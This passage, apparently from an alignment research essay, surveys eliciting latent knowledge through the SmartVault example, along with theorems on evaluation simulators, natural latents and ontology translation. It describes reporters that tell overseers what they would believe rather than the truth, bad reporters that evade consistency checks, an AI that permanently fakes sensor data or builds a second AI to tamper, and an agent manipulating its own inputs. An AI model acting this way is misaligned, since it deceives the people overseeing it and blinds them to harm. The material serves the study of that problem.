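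Even an irregular concept may have a short indirect description. If a predictor represented the world as quarks, the reporter could contain a few facts about diamond, such as that it is rare, hard and sparkly and comes from deep in the earth, and a procedure that searches for a function of the quarks that fits those facts. It would then not need to list every arrangement of quarks that counts as diamond. Christiano and colleagues consider this one of their more promising ideas. However, a human simulator, which gives whatever answers a person would expect, fits all the same facts, so the search has to exclude it somehow.

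The fixed number of bits needed for the simulator could also be lower than it seems. The predictor forecasts a world that includes people, so it probably already contains a model of how they think, which the reporter could reuse. If reusing it cut the simulator in the invented case from 1,000,000 bits to 100,000, the break-even point would fall from 20,000 variables to 2,000.

The builder can also penalise a reporter for working with many different predictors. A translator fitted to one predictor produces nonsense when attached to another, because it relies on, say, variables 38 and 187 meaning particular things. A human simulator needs only the forecast footage, so it works with many predictors. But a bad reporter can avoid the penalty by storing a description of the predictor it was trained with and giving nonsense answers whenever it is attached to a different one. That description can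 be short if the predictor is simple to describe, as a simulation of physics might be, even if it has an enormous number of variables.

### Computation time

Penalizing computation time makes training more likely to produce the translator. To answer even one question, the simulator has to infer what a person would conclude about the whole scene, whereas the translator can look up results that the predictor has already computed. The translator may still need a lot of computation, because the predictor has 10 trillion variables and even a little work on each relevant one adds up. But the simulator may also slow down as scenes get more complicated, because it has to infer as much as it can from the footage instead of reusing the predictor's inferences.

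The result therefore depends on the training cases. If they are easy to interpret using the human's model, the simulator needs a roughly fixed amount of computation, and the translator will be slower than the simulator when the predictor is large enough. If they are too hard, the translator has no advantage. For example, both reporters would probably fail on a scene that can only be understood by breaking a code. The builder needs cases that take a lot of computation to interpret from the footage, that the predictor has already interpreted, and that someone can label correctly. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out such a dataset, and they regarded this counterexample as much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

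They also considered including the predictor's computation when measuring how much computation the reporter uses. The predictor computes the forecast footage last, so a reporter that depends on the footage would be counted as using all the computation before it. For example, a robber might put a fake screen in front of the camera and take the diamond, and the screen might rip hours later. A translator can answer that the diamond is gone once the predictor has computed the theft, but a simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed the rip, because its answer depends on whether a person would find out.

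The order is reversed if another robber first tampers with the camera, so well that nobody could ever notice, and decides later whether to take the diamond. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, that determines that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. The fastest reporter stops as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so, so here it stops after the tampering and answers "Yes", even if the robber later takes the diamond.

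### Consistency

People may be able to catch a bad reporter by comparing its answers across questions and inputs. If two break-ins are almost identical but tampering is visible in only one, a human simulator reports tampering only in that one. Each answer looks reasonable by itself, but the difference between them is suspicious.

Christiano and colleagues give a subtler, numerical example. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. In general, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. However, some action plans repeatedly access the same place in memory, which can corrupt the camera. The predictor's model accounts for this and puts the chance of tampering at 49% under such plans. People can see the repeated access but don't know why it matters, so they still put the chance at 1%.

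With such a plan, the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond about 50% of the time. A person who saw that footage would consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely, because their own model assigns each a 1% chance. The human simulator therefore splits the 50% evenly between them.

| Probability, given repeated memory access | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The camera has been corrupted | 49% | 25% |
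| The diamond is safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | About 0.5% | Under 1% |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | About 0.5% | About 6% |

Two unrelated events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time, but the simulator almost never reports both, because either one explains the footage and makes the other unnecessary. This negative correlation suggests that the answers come from a person's reasoning about the footage, so the builder can penalise the correlation.

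A bad reporter could learn to hide the correlation by starting with the simulator's answers and adjusting them until they look right. To do this, it has to know where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the huge predictor many times. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a medium-sized model could be enough. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human's model, a model only twice the size of the human's would take little compute to run and might still find many of people's mistakes. A reader doubted that such a small improvement would find most of them. ARC replied that it would find the largest mistakes, which cause the most suspicious correlations. This is a guess about how human errors are distributed, and Christiano and colleagues call their argument against consistency checks far from watertight. They think a check could exist under which honest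 answers take less compute than any other way of staying consistent, but they haven't found one.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more or are more sensitive to changes in the predictor's state. A reporter can earn this reward by working out which situations a person would consider possible given the footage, then picking one using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. Its answers then depend on the predictor's variables but not on what those variables represent.

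Christiano and colleagues were most excited by the approach of asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. Suppose a reporter's answers always fit the rule that a diamond present at 10 minutes is probably still there at 11. A translator might be consistent because the predictor has a variable for each of these facts and a strong connection between them. A simulator is consistent because it searches for a story in which diamonds stay put. If researchers could define and detect this difference, the right reason would be hard for a bad reporter to imitate. However, Christiano and colleagues had no precise definition of a reason.

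They also suggest that anyone who has to deploy a system before these questions are settled should train many reporters, with different penalties and kinds of data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. A human simulator is unlikely to report tampering that a person wouldn't report, so a single dissenting reporter is informative. This precaution needs only one reporter to detect the problem, but none will if they are all human simulators.

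### Existence and selection

These arguments involve two separate problems. The first, existence, is whether some function of the predictor's variables gives the correct value of a human concept. The second, selection, is whether training finds that function when others, such as the human simulator, fit the labels equally well. Translation succeeds only if the function exists and training finds it. ARC assumes existence and works on selection.

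Friedl, Ward and colleagues (June 2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that selection can fail even without any mismatch. They represent the world as a causal influence diagram, which is like a Bayes net with two extra kinds of node, one for an agent's decision and one for its training reward. The decision D is the agent's answer to a question about some variable Y, such as whether the sun was shining. If developers see only temperature, rainfall and wind speed, Y is latent for them, so they can't base the reward directly on it.

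The paper distinguishes truthful answers from honest ones. An answer y is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if y is the most probable value according to the agent's own model A, given what the agent observes:

P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | observations) for every possible value y′

A football referee who wrongly calls a player offside because he trusts a linesman is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for an agent that is capable enough and observes enough to determine Y. Rewarding true answers therefore seems like a good way to train honesty.

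However, an evaluator has to judge which answers are true. "Evaluation simulator" is the paper's term for a reporter that gives the evaluator's verdict. It includes the human simulator and also covers cases where the evaluator isn't a person. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, then, again under certain conditions, every agent that performs perfectly in training is an evaluation simulator, because copying the mistakes earns more reward.

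The main theorem covers an evaluator that is always right during training but would be wrong in at least one situation outside it. If a training strategy might return any agent that performs perfectly in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator, which gives the evaluator's answer, instead of an honest agent. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and makes no mistakes on the training examples, but would miss some cleverly hidden bugs. The proof relies on the fact that the true answer and the engineer's answer are the same on every training example, so an agent that perfectly predicts the engineer's answers also gets a perfect score, and the strategy might return it. When that agent meets a bug the engineer would miss, it gives the engineer's wrong answer.

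The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the definition of "indifferent". A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The theorem gives no probability that training will go wrong, and it doesn't cover a strategy known to favour honest agents. The paper concludes that no feedback strategy based on behaviour alone can guarantee honesty, which is reasonable because the two agents behave identically in training. But real training algorithms don't select at random among networks with the same behaviour. They are biased towards some of these networks, and the penalties on length, time and inconsistency are attempts to make that bias useful.

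*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes conditions under which easy cases determine the answers to hard ones. If a linear translation exists, so that each human feature is a weighted sum of the model's features, the ambiguity disappears when the situations people understand are varied enough. An invented version of the SmartVault shows how much variety this can require. The predictor has three variables, each 0 or 1: d for whether the diamond is there, c for whether the camera shows one, and s for whether there are visible signs of tampering.

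| Situation | d | c | s | Translator: d | Simulator: c − s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Theft in plain view | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clumsily hidden theft | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfectly hidden theft | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first three situations, d always equals c − s, so no number of extra labelled examples of them would separate the two reporters. One correctly labelled example of the fourth would rule out the simulator and leave the translator as the only weighted sum that fits. But people can't label the fourth from the footage. If they learn the truth some other way, for example by visiting the vault, the predictor may have a variable for what the visitor sees, and a new simulator can use that variable too. The labels only help if they are right in some case where the simulator's version of the evidence would lead to a wrong answer.

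More recently, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposed training a language model under oversight of varying quality and including that quality in the model's input. In deployment, developers ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. The hope is that the model will extrapolate from poor and good evaluators to the truth. ARC had already discussed a similar idea with a reader, who suggested training against a series of increasingly capable evaluators. ARC replied that, in the worst case, the model might learn to imitate the best evaluator in the series and so miss whatever that evaluator can't detect. Experiments would be needed to show how often this happens in practice.

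In the table above, and in the theorem of Friedl and colleagues, the agent has a variable for exactly what people are asking about, so the translator only has to read that variable. In the earlier invented case this takes 50 bits, compared with 1,000,000 for a simulator built from scratch, so even a simple penalty on length might select the translator. Mismatch removes this advantage by making the translator longer and slower. The advantage may also disappear without mismatch if the predictor has a single variable for what people will believe about the diamond, because reading that variable also takes 50 bits. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the predictor might have such a "human thinks there is a diamond" neuron, and that researchers might recognise it by its connections to other neurons.

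Mismatch also affects what counts as an honest answer. The definition above uses the probability the agent's model assigns to each value of Y, so it only works if Y is in that model. Friedl and colleagues therefore assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the world it describes, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. If the model lacks Y but some function of its variables gives the value of Y, the definition can be extended by using that function to calculate the probabilities. If there is no such function, P_A(Y = y) is undefined, and the paper leaves open what an honest answer would be.

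## When one set of variables can be translated into another

Christiano and colleagues assume that some function of the predictor's variables gives the correct value of each human concept, but accurate predictions don't guarantee that such a function exists. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) connect this difficulty to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's 1975 discussion of theories that fit the same observations but describe different underlying things. Quine had earlier made a similar point about language, which philosophers call the indeterminacy of translation. A linguist who hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past may translate it as "rabbit", but the speakers could mean "undetached part of a rabbit", and Quine argued that no evidence about their behaviour would settle which they meant.

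### Two models of two bits

The same problem arises in a very small example. Alice and Bob each have a model of two bits, X₁ and X₂. Each bit is 0 or 1 equally often, and the two bits are equal 90% of the time.

Alice explains the agreement with a hidden fair bit. Each observed bit copies the hidden one, with an independent chance e of getting it wrong. The observed bits agree when both copies are right or both are wrong, so

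(1 − e)² + e² = 0.9

which gives e ≈ 5.3%. Bob has no hidden cause. His only variable is X₁ itself, and in his model X₂ matches it with probability 90%. Both models give a probability of 45% to each of 00 and 11, and 5% to each of 01 and 10, so no amount of data on these bits could favour one model over the other.

If someone asks Bob for the value of Alice's hidden bit, the best he can do is report X₁, which is right 94.7% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is

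−0.947 log₂ 0.947 − 0.053 log₂ 0.053 ≈ 0.30 bits

compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. More labelled examples wouldn't reduce it, because Bob's variable contains nothing else to consult. Alice can't always tell either. When the two observed bits differ, her own model gives the hidden bit a 50% chance of being 1.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can choose a variable that Bob is certain to be able to express in his own terms. They assume that both give the same probabilities to two observations X₁ and X₂, which can now be anything from single bits to hours of video. They also assume that each person's latent variable accounts for everything the two observations have in common. They call this condition mediation. A variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if the two are independent once we know its value:

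P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

In the two-bit example, X₁ and X₂ are independent given either Alice's variable or Bob's. Given Alice's hidden bit, the only remaining variation comes from unrelated copying errors. Given X₁, X₁ has no remaining variation that could correlate with X₂.

Redundancy means that each observation alone determines Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Neither Alice's hidden bit nor Bob's variable is a natural latent, because X₁ reveals Alice's bit only 94.7% of the time and X₂ reveals Bob's variable only 90% of the time.

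Let A, B and C be independent fair bits, and let the observations be the pairs X₁ = (A, B) and X₂ = (A, C). A is a natural latent because either pair alone determines it, and the pairs are independent given A. If Alice uses A, Bob may use another variable that mediates between the pairs, such as (A, B), (A, C) or (A, B, C), and he can compute A from any of these.

The main theorem generalizes this. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of any variable Bob uses that mediates between the same observations. The exact case has a short proof. When Bob's variable is fixed at one value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both equal Alice's variable, so they always equal each other. If Alice's variable could still take two different values, with probabilities p and q, then f₁(X₁) would take the first value while f₂(X₂) took the second with probability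 pq. That probability is above zero, which contradicts their always being equal. Each value of Bob's variable therefore allows only one value of Alice's.

The converse also holds. Bob can use X₁ as his variable, as he did in the two-bit example, because X₁ always mediates between itself and X₂. He can use X₂ for the same reason. If Alice wants a variable that is a function of whatever Bob picks, it has to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is redundancy. Without further assumptions about Bob, natural latents are therefore the only variables guaranteed to be a function of his.

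Sometimes no natural latent exists. In the two-bit example, all four combinations of X₁ and X₂ occur, so f₁(0) and f₁(1) would each have to equal both f₂(0) and f₂(1). Only a constant satisfies this, and a constant can't explain why the bits tend to agree, so Alice couldn't have avoided the problem by choosing a better variable.

In practice, natural latents are usually approximate. Any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives almost the same estimate of its temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of well-separated chunks are almost independent. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent over the chunks. For such cases, Wentworth and Lorell prove that

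H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The left side is the uncertainty that remains about Alice's variable once Bob's is known. On the right, ε_med measures how far the observations are from being independent given Bob's variable, and ε_red is the most uncertainty that either observation alone leaves about Alice's variable. In the two-bit example, the bound is 0 + 2 × 0.30 = 0.60 bits, twice the actual uncertainty.

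The paper's example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, because the majority sides usually differ only if the coin is almost fair. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so by the theorem the bias determines the side Carol noted to within about 0.12 bits.

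### What the guarantee leaves out

The SmartVault doesn't meet the theorem's conditions very well. The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, but the vault's predictor is useful because it predicts better than people do. Alice and Bob may disagree about other observations, so the theorem can still apply to the parts of the world that people and the predictor forecast equally well.

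Redundancy is a greater obstacle, since the theorem doesn't show that human concepts are natural latents. Let X₁ be the camera footage and X₂ what a guard finds on opening the vault. Suppose the footage always shows a diamond, even in the 1% of cases where a thief has secretly taken it. The footage doesn't reveal the theft, so "the diamond is there" isn't redundant over these two observations. Because the footage never varies, it is independent of what the guard finds, even without conditioning on a latent variable. Bob could therefore use a constant variable, which satisfies every assumption but carries no information about thefts. The approximate theorem doesn't help, because it measures uncertainty averaged over all cases. A 1% chance of theft amounts to 0.08 bits in total, and the bound allows 0.16.

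A theft could be a natural latent over other observations, such as the guard's report and an insurer's inspection a week later. But a predictor that forecasts only footage doesn't need a variable that mediates between those two. Natural latents are also of limited use to someone who wants hidden knowledge, because by definition they can be computed from either observation. A person who has one observation and knows the right function doesn't need the model. The guarantee is more useful for forecasts, when neither observation is available yet.

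The theorem also puts no limit on how complicated the translating function is. In the three-bit example, Bob could store B and a bit S that is 1 when A and B differ and 0 when they match. S and B together determine A, but neither alone carries any information about A, and no linear probe can compute A from the two. If Bob instead stores 50 random bits and uses S to record whether the sum of A and all 50 is odd, his 51 bits still determine A, but any 50 of them carry no information about it. A researcher who overlooked a single bit would conclude that Bob's model had no information about A.

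Trained networks may rarely scramble information like this. Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between observations. A system that has to predict one observation from another through a narrow channel should tend to keep that variable and drop other information. They present this as an intuition rather than a result, and how far real models converge has to be measured. Even where a simple function exists, the theorem doesn't show that training a reporter on human labels would find it.

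### Several shared variables

Real observations share more than one thing, and different groups of observations share different things. Suppose there are three observations, X₁ = (A, B), X₂ = (A, B) and X₃ = A. No natural latent exists over all three, because X₁ and X₂ still share B once A is known, and the pair (A, B) can't be recovered from X₃.

Condensation, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, covers such cases by giving a model a separate latent variable for each group of observations. Here A is the variable for all three observations, and B is the variable for X₁ and X₂. In a perfect condensation, any one observation in a group determines that group's variable. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's agreement theorem.

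The general theorem gives a weaker guarantee. Two people with perfect condensations are certain to agree about a variable only if they combine it with the variables of the larger groups that contain its group. For example, Alice could use A and B while Bob uses A and S, where S again records whether A and B differ. Each can work out the other's pair. But B alone carries no information about S, even though both fill the same place in their models, as the extra variable that X₁ and X₂ share. *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) summarises the theory as roughly the claim that there is a right answer to which concepts are in some data. In this example, the right answer includes the combined information in the pair but not how to split it into two variables.

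When a condensation is only approximate, the correspondence can be looser. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) considers a random walk, in which a position moves up or down by the same amount at each step. One model might record the position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on. Another might divide the walk at different points. A few variables from one model then approximately determine each variable of the other, although the variables don't match one to one. The survey also describes stricter conditions that should make them do so. It illustrates these conditions with a simple example, rolls of dice with unknown biases, and calls for less artificial examples.

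In mainstream machine learning, *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) shows that hidden concepts can be identified if the classes in the data are diverse enough, and gives partial guarantees for cases where that condition doesn't hold everywhere.

### Maps from a new ontology to an old one

Researchers can also look for the best available map between two particular ontologies without that guarantee. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) does this for an agent whose goal refers to an outdated model of the world. For example, an agent that uses classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects, it may no longer be clear which states achieve the goal.

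The goal is a utility function U, which assigns a number to each state in the old ontology O₀. To extend U to the new ontology O₁, de Blanc looks for a map φ from O₁ to O₀ and uses U∘φ as the new utility function, so the agent translates a new state into old terms and then applies U. A new state may not match any single old one, so φ gives each old state a probability and the agent averages their utilities, weighted by probability. The map runs in the same direction as a direct translator.

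The agent's builders could avoid the problem by defining its goal in terms of its sensory input, which stays the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the input is only a proxy for the changes the builders care about, and the agent may try to manipulate it. Good footage is a poor goal for the SmartVault for the same reason.

To find φ, de Blanc adds a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ even though it may not be an exact inverse. Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be tables of the probabilities of moving between states after action x in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ be tables of what the agent senses in each state. A good pair of maps should satisfy

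T₁ˣ ≈ φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ  and  A₁ ≈ A₀ φ

The left-hand condition compares two ways to predict the result of an action in the new model. The agent can predict the result directly, or translate the state into the old model, predict the result there, and translate it back. The right-hand condition does the same for what the agent senses. De Blanc adds the corresponding conditions for simulating the old model with the new one, and picks the maps that minimise the total error.

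The paper tests this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent can move left or right and can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It believed that the corridor had four cells and then discovers that there are five. This is the best map that a simple search found in ten runs:

| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model | Utility if the goal was old cell 4 (the right end) | Utility if the goal was old cell 3 |
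|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent's actual goal carries over as intended, but it is an easy case because the agent can sense when it has reached the end. The last column shows the same map applied to a different goal, where the middle cell gets half the utility. The map also loses information. If the agent translates the new middle cell into the old model and back, it gets the middle cell only 28% of the time and usually gets a neighbouring cell.

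De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large ontologies. Unlike the natural latents theorem, the method always produces a map, even between two models that have little in common, and a large remaining error would be the only sign of the mismatch.

### Linear translation

A neural network has far too many states for tables like these. The linear translation in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* needs only weighted sums. For each possible course of events ξ, let λ(ξ) list how strongly each human feature is present, and let λ̂(ξ) do the same for the model's features. A linear ontology translation is a table of weights Ψ such that

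Ψ λ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every possible ξ

The translation must meet a further condition because people give feedback on what they believe happened. Let ε(o) list the features that a person believes are present after observing o, and let ε̂(o) express that belief in the model's features. The translation is belief-compatible if Ψ ε̂(o) = ε(o) as well. This approach needs a model of people's beliefs, including mistaken ones. Researchers use this model to interpret people's feedback, whereas a human simulator uses such a model to answer questions.

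In the paper's example, someone evaluates code. The features below come from the paper, and the ratings are invented. Each rating is the sum of the features the evaluator notices, weighted −5 for a vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity.

| Code sample | Vulnerability noticed | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
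| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Sample 4 contains a vulnerability that the evaluator misses. A researcher who knows what the evaluator noticed can work out the other three weights from samples 1 to 4, but the weight for vulnerabilities could be anything, even positive. A system trained on a positive weight would learn to write insecure code. Sample 5 shows that the weight is −5. The researcher can then correct the rating of sample 4 from 3 to −5 + 3 = −2 without asking the evaluator to look again.

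The correction depends on knowing which features matter, which ones each sample has and which ones the evaluator noticed. The paper proposes getting the features from large pretrained models. It cites sparse autoencoders as a reason for optimism, since they already use weighted sums to map activations to features that people can interpret. But a concept can be a simple function of a model's variables without being a weighted sum of them, as with disc colours in Othello-GPT.

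A model can also satisfy the definitions in a useless way. The paper describes a model with a single feature, "goodness", whose strength in each course of events equals how much the person values that course of events. Such a model fits any values and any feedback, but nobody could write it down without already knowing the values they were trying to learn.

### Interpretations that fit too easily

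A translation that fits people's answers is weak evidence if a fitting translation would have existed for any answers they gave. Model theory, the branch of logic that studies how interpretations make sentences true, suggests this is a serious problem. An interpretation assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each property. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of first-order sentences has an interpretation that makes all of them true.

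In elicitation, the sentences to be interpreted are people's answers, and the interpreter looks for their meanings among the predictor's internal states. If there are enough states and the interpreter can assign words to them freely, it can make every training answer true, including the mistaken ones. A reporter that did this would be a translator in a sense, but it would give the words the wrong meanings. *ELK Thought Dump* also treats ascribing meaning as central to the elicitation problem.

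Suppose the predictor has 1,000 possible states and people have labelled 20 of them "diamond" or "no diamond". If "diamond" can mean any set of states, 2^980 sets agree with every label. Each unlabelled state is in exactly half of these sets, so the labels provide no information about whether it counts as "diamond".

A wrong interpretation can still give right answers. An interpreter could use the predictor's variable for eggs as the meaning of "diamond" and its variable for diamonds as the meaning of "egg", then adjust every other word so that each sentence stays true or false as before. This would mislead a researcher who wanted to find the diamond variable and change it, but not someone who only asked questions. For elicitation, the dangerous interpretations are those that give the same answers as the right one in training but different answers elsewhere.

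Requiring a single short rule for all cases excludes most possible translations. Fewer than 2^101 rules can be described in 100 bits or less, while 1,000 yes/no labels can form 2^1000 patterns, so a rule that short is extremely unlikely to fit 1,000 labels by chance. A list of the labelled states would be much too long to qualify. But a human simulator, which predicts people's beliefs, could qualify because the labels follow those beliefs.

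De Blanc's approach also requires the interpretation to match how the world changes. People know that a guard who opens the vault will find a diamond only if one is there. If "diamond" means "the footage shows a diamond", this rule fails after a hidden theft, and a predictor that also models the guard could reveal the failure. However, the test favours interpretations that agree with people's model of the world, so it can favour the wrong one where that model is mistaken. It also can't distinguish things that play identical roles, so if there are two identical vaults, it can't determine from structure alone which of the predictor's variables belongs to which vault.

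Natural latents leave much less freedom. Any two natural latents over the same observations are functions of each other, so once a researcher has specified the observations, only the names of the values remain open. For the bit A in the three-bit example, there are two ways to assign "diamond" and "no diamond" to its values, and one correct label decides between them. A concept with k values needs labels for k − 1 of them. This is a strong answer to the objection, but only for concepts that are natural latents. It doesn't cover the hidden theft, which wasn't a natural latent over the footage and the guard's report.

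Researchers can also use evidence other than labels. Intervening on a variable shows what it does in the network, which rules out interpretations that treat the network's states as blank symbols. A variable's history may also help, just as the meaning of a name depends partly on how people introduced it. Researchers who follow a variable from its first appearance in training can see which examples produced it, but they still have to interpret it correctly.

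## Whether a human concept has an answer in unfamiliar situations

Suppose the SmartVault predictor forecasts that a machine will take the diamond apart atom by atom and then rebuild it from the same atoms in the same arrangement, and a researcher can read the position of every atom off the predictor. Some people would say the owner's diamond is in the vault at the end, since the material and its form are the same. Others would say the machine destroyed the diamond and made a perfect copy. More information about the atoms wouldn't settle the disagreement, because people learned what "the same diamond" means from stones that nobody takes apart.

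However carefully people define a concept that applies to the physical world, a situation may come up that the definition doesn't cover. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this "open texture". In such a situation, there may be no right answer for a direct translator to give.

### Sensors replaced for good

The post *Is ELK enough?* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") describes a case that is only superficially similar, in which the vault's AI follows a plan to feed false data to every sensor and never restore the real input. The false data match what the sensors would have recorded if the AI had done nothing. Nobody who relies on the sensors can ever find out what happened to the diamond.

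"The diamond is in the vault" still has a clear meaning once the real input is gone. A thief who took the diamond would still have it in a bag, and the ordinary concept covers that case, so the post treats the diamond's position as unambiguous. The logical positivists held that a statement about the world has meaning only if experience could confirm it. On a crude version of that view, the statement about the diamond would become meaningless once the real input was gone.

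Before the switch, the predictor needs a variable for the real diamond. After the switch, the real diamond no longer affects the footage, so an efficient predictor could stop tracking it and reuse the variable for the simulated diamond. A direct translator that reads this variable would then answer "Yes" whether or not a thief had taken the real diamond.

Asking whether anything has tampered with the sensors would expose the problem, because the predictor can safely reuse the variable only if it has inferred that the real input won't return. The post then describes a plan that builds a second AI, smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't forecast what this AI will do, only that the footage will look normal, much as a chess player can foresee losing to Magnus Carlsen without foreseeing the moves. The predictor may then have no variable for tampering either, and it becomes more useful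 to ask whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper with the sensors. The post raises the concern that there may be many more such cases, and that someone would have to think of the right question for each.

A commenter replied that an AI can't carry out a harmful plan using information it doesn't have. The post's author answered that the planner, the component that chooses actions, might have information that the predictor lacks. They agreed that the examples are much less convincing if the reporter can also access the planner's computation. By ARC's informal criteria, the efficient predictor doesn't count as knowing where the diamond is, so the reporter isn't leaving anything out, though the owner still gets a wrong answer.

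### The argument from values

One attraction of elicitation is that people only have to teach a system their concepts. They can then ask what a plan would do and judge the result by their own values. Alex Flint, Robert Miles and others have argued that concepts and values don't separate so neatly. The fullest version of the argument is in *Implications of automated ontology identification*, and it goes roughly like this:

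1. People label a limited set of easy cases with answers to objective questions, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" These labels contain no information about people's values.
2. A successful method uses the labels to find a reporter that is never wrong when it answers "Yes", and that answers "Yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.
3. People can add the new cases to the labelled set and run the method again. If they can always find a predictor that computes something useful for the remaining cases, they end up with correct answers to all of them.
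4. Some cases are so unfamiliar that people would have to revise their concepts before they could answer.
5. People revise their concepts partly according to what they want to use them for.
6. Correct answers in those cases therefore depend on people's values, which the labels don't contain. So no method can do what the second step requires using such labels alone.

The write-up supports the fifth step with a story about a paragliding event whose organisers distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. A very experienced pilot then arrived from another country without a local licence. Nobody disputed the facts, but there were several sensible ways to extend the categories, and the organisers chose one that suited their goals.

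Flint gives a sharper example in the discussion below the write-up. A robot surgeon turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog starves because the molecules in all food on Earth have the wrong handedness for its body to use. Mirroring a diamond, by contrast, does no harm. Someone who had never heard of molecular handedness could label thousands of healthy dogs, and the labels would not show that mirroring a dog is fatal while rotating it is harmless.

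Flint and the other authors looked for a formal proof of impossibility but did not find one. Several commenters objected to the third step. One imagined a system with 20 switches and about a million possible settings, half of them safe. If the method has a 1 in 1,024 chance of mislabeling each setting, the chance that it labels all the safe ones correctly is less than 1 in 10^222. The authors accepted that they would probably have to weaken the requirement that the method never be wrong. They suggested training several reporters on different kinds of sensor data and trusting only the answers they all agree on, but this helps less if the reporters make the same mistakes.

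Another commenter noticed that the meaning of "all cases" changes during the argument, which I think is a more serious problem than the arithmetic. At first the write-up considers only cases where the question has an objective answer, which excludes a diamond that someone has ground to dust. Repeating the method can cover at most those cases, but the fourth step concerns cases outside that set. The best remaining defence is that a reporter has to recognise which cases belong to the set, and that this also depends on values, since mirroring a dog takes it outside the set but mirroring a diamond does not.

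### Answering "ambiguous"

A concept can be useful without being defined in every situation. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" about the rebuilt diamond, and a planner that looks for a clear "Yes" would then choose a plan that keeps the diamond intact. For this to work, the reporter only has to avoid answering "Yes" where the concept doesn't apply, which should take much less information about people's values than finding the concept's exact boundary.

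The labels may contain some of that information. If every pilot in the training data has both a license and experience or has neither, a system could detect that the foreign pilot has only one of the two and decline to answer. But a reporter that declined whenever anything was new would also reject plans that protect the diamond in ways people don't understand, and such plans are the reason for building the SmartVault. Developers who accepted that loss could fall behind less cautious ones.

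The dog is also a weaker example than it seems, because anyone who learned that it was about to starve would object to the surgery, whatever they thought "healthy" meant. Asking "Will the dog be able to eat?" would reveal the problem, but as with the sensors, someone has to think of asking.

Experiments can test whether existing methods would produce an answer like "ambiguous". In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use either no labels or only labels for much easier statements. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a mixture of solutions to school maths problems, which are right or wrong, and political claims about what ought to happen. A good method would give correct solutions high truth scores, incorrect ones low scores, and political claims something in between.

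They then calculated how much of the variation in the scores came from the maths, where 50% means maths and politics contributed equally. Every method stayed below 60%, so the methods were about as confident about politics as about maths, even though some distinguished correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. The test isn't a close match for the rebuilt diamond, because people who disagree about a political claim usually understand it in much the same way. The two sources also differ so much in style that some methods just told them apart. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a reporter will become less confident where a question has no definite answer.

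### Narrow elicitation

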